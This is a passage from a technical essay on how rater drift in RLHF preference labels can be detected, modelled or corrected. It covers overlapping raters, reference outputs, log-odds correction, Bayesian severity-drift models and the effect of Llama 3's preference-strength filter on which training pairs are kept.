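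Pairwise comparison would cancel a uniform difference in strictness between raters, but not a difference in taste. The two interview reviewers mostly agreed on whether the video had frozen, and differed most on questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. New preference raters might similarly agree with the old ones about broken links but disagree about tone. A developer who rotates raters should therefore replace only some of them at a time and have old and new raters judge some of the same pairs.

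Overlap doesn't detect a shift that all raters share. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had become more lenient, the scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. They checked support tickets and found that interview-related ones fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones. RLHF developers rarely have such a direct outside measure of tone, since users may also have adapted to the model.

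Including reference outputs in each session, such as human-written answers or responses from a frozen model, keeps raters from seeing only the current policy's style. In Wei and colleagues' model, reference data can also stop a small initial advantage from growing. If a fifth of the comparisons involve only reference outputs, the developer gives up a fifth of the labels on the current policy, though some of the reference comparisons can also serve as anchors. The choice of reference will also influence the raters' standards.

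### Correcting labels afterwards

Instead of preventing drift, a developer can try to remove it from the labels. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for probabilities and corrected them with a linear-in-log-odds formula:

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one. The parameter α makes judgments more or less extreme, and β shifts them all in one direction. Epping and colleagues estimated both from images with known answers.

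When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, correcting each participant's judgments separately raised the share of blasts that the average participant missed from about 35–40% to about 60%. Averaging these corrected judgments in groups of nine and then correcting the averages reduced the misses to about 9%, because averaging left a consistent error that the second correction could remove.

For preferences, p could be the rater's probability that the confident answer is better. In the earlier tone example, drift raises it from 43% to 52%, a change of 0.4 in log-odds. Setting α to 1 and β to −0.4 would undo the change for that pair. A pair that differed half as much in tone would drift by only 0.2, and the same correction would overshoot, so the correction has to scale with the difference in tone. Preferences also have no known answer to correct toward. The developer would probably use first-week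 labels on anchors instead, which would remove anything useful the raters had learned since.

Educational researchers have more detailed models of drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives every rater r a severity β_{r,t} on each day t, which varies around the previous day's value:

β_{r,t} ~ N(β_{r,t−1}, σ_r)

Here σ_r is the standard deviation and shows how much that rater tends to drift. In simulations with two raters per essay, linking the days in this way reduced the average error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. Severity cancels in pairwise choices, so a version for RLHF would instead track the weight w_{r,t} that each rater puts on a trait a, such as confidence:

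log-odds of preferring y to y′ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + w_{r,t} · (a(y) − a(y′))

Raters would need to judge some of the same pairs, and some pairs would have to recur across weeks. Otherwise, the model couldn't distinguish a growing preference for confidence among all the raters from an improvement in the newest confident answers. The developer also has to choose which trait to track in advance, and would miss drift in any other.

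A simpler method gives less weight to labels from raters who have read more of the policy's outputs. If half the labels come from heavily exposed raters and each counts a quarter as much as the others, their share of the total weight falls from 50% to 20%. In the tone example, this reduces the shift in the average choice from about five percentage points to two. It also reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter. The method may give less weight to the best judgments, since exposed raters are often the experienced ones. And if they label most of the newest outputs, down-weighting them brings back the shortage of relevant data that on-policy collection was meant to fix.

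### When strength ratings decide which pairs count

These checks should cover how strongly raters prefer a response, as well as which one they choose. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs that annotators rated "better" or "significantly better", and discarded those rated "slightly better" or "marginally better". It also dropped the margin term used in Llama 2's reward model loss, so the strength rating decided only whether a pair was used for training.

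Drift in strength ratings can then change the training data even if every rater keeps choosing the same responses. For example, annotators might judge 1,000 similar pairs, choosing the confident answer in 500 and the accurate one in the other 500. At first, they rate 60% of their choices in each group "better" or stronger. Later, the share is still 60% for confident answers but only 30% for accurate ones.

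| Period | Confident choices kept | Accurate choices kept | Confident answer's share of the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Later weeks | 300 | 150 | 67% |

A reward model fitted to the later labels would score the confident answer 0.69 points higher than the other answer. With the same penalty and reference model as in the earlier tone example, the ideal policy would give the confident answer about 99.9% of the time. Checking which response annotators chose would not reveal any drift.

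The filter can also change which qualities the reward model learns about. If annotators get used to differences in tone and start calling them slight, the filter will remove pairs that differ mainly in tone and keep those that differ in accuracy. The reward model would then have fewer labels about which tone people prefer, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

Keeping a fixed share of each annotator's strongest preferences would correct for an annotator who becomes more cautious about every rating, but not for the imbalance in the table. It would also keep weaker preferences if the responses had in fact become more alike. Training on all the choices would avoid the filter's bias but bring back the close calls that Meta wanted to exclude. A developer who keeps the filter can have annotators rate some anchors again, including preference strength, and compare how often each kind of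 answer passes the threshold in the first and last weeks.
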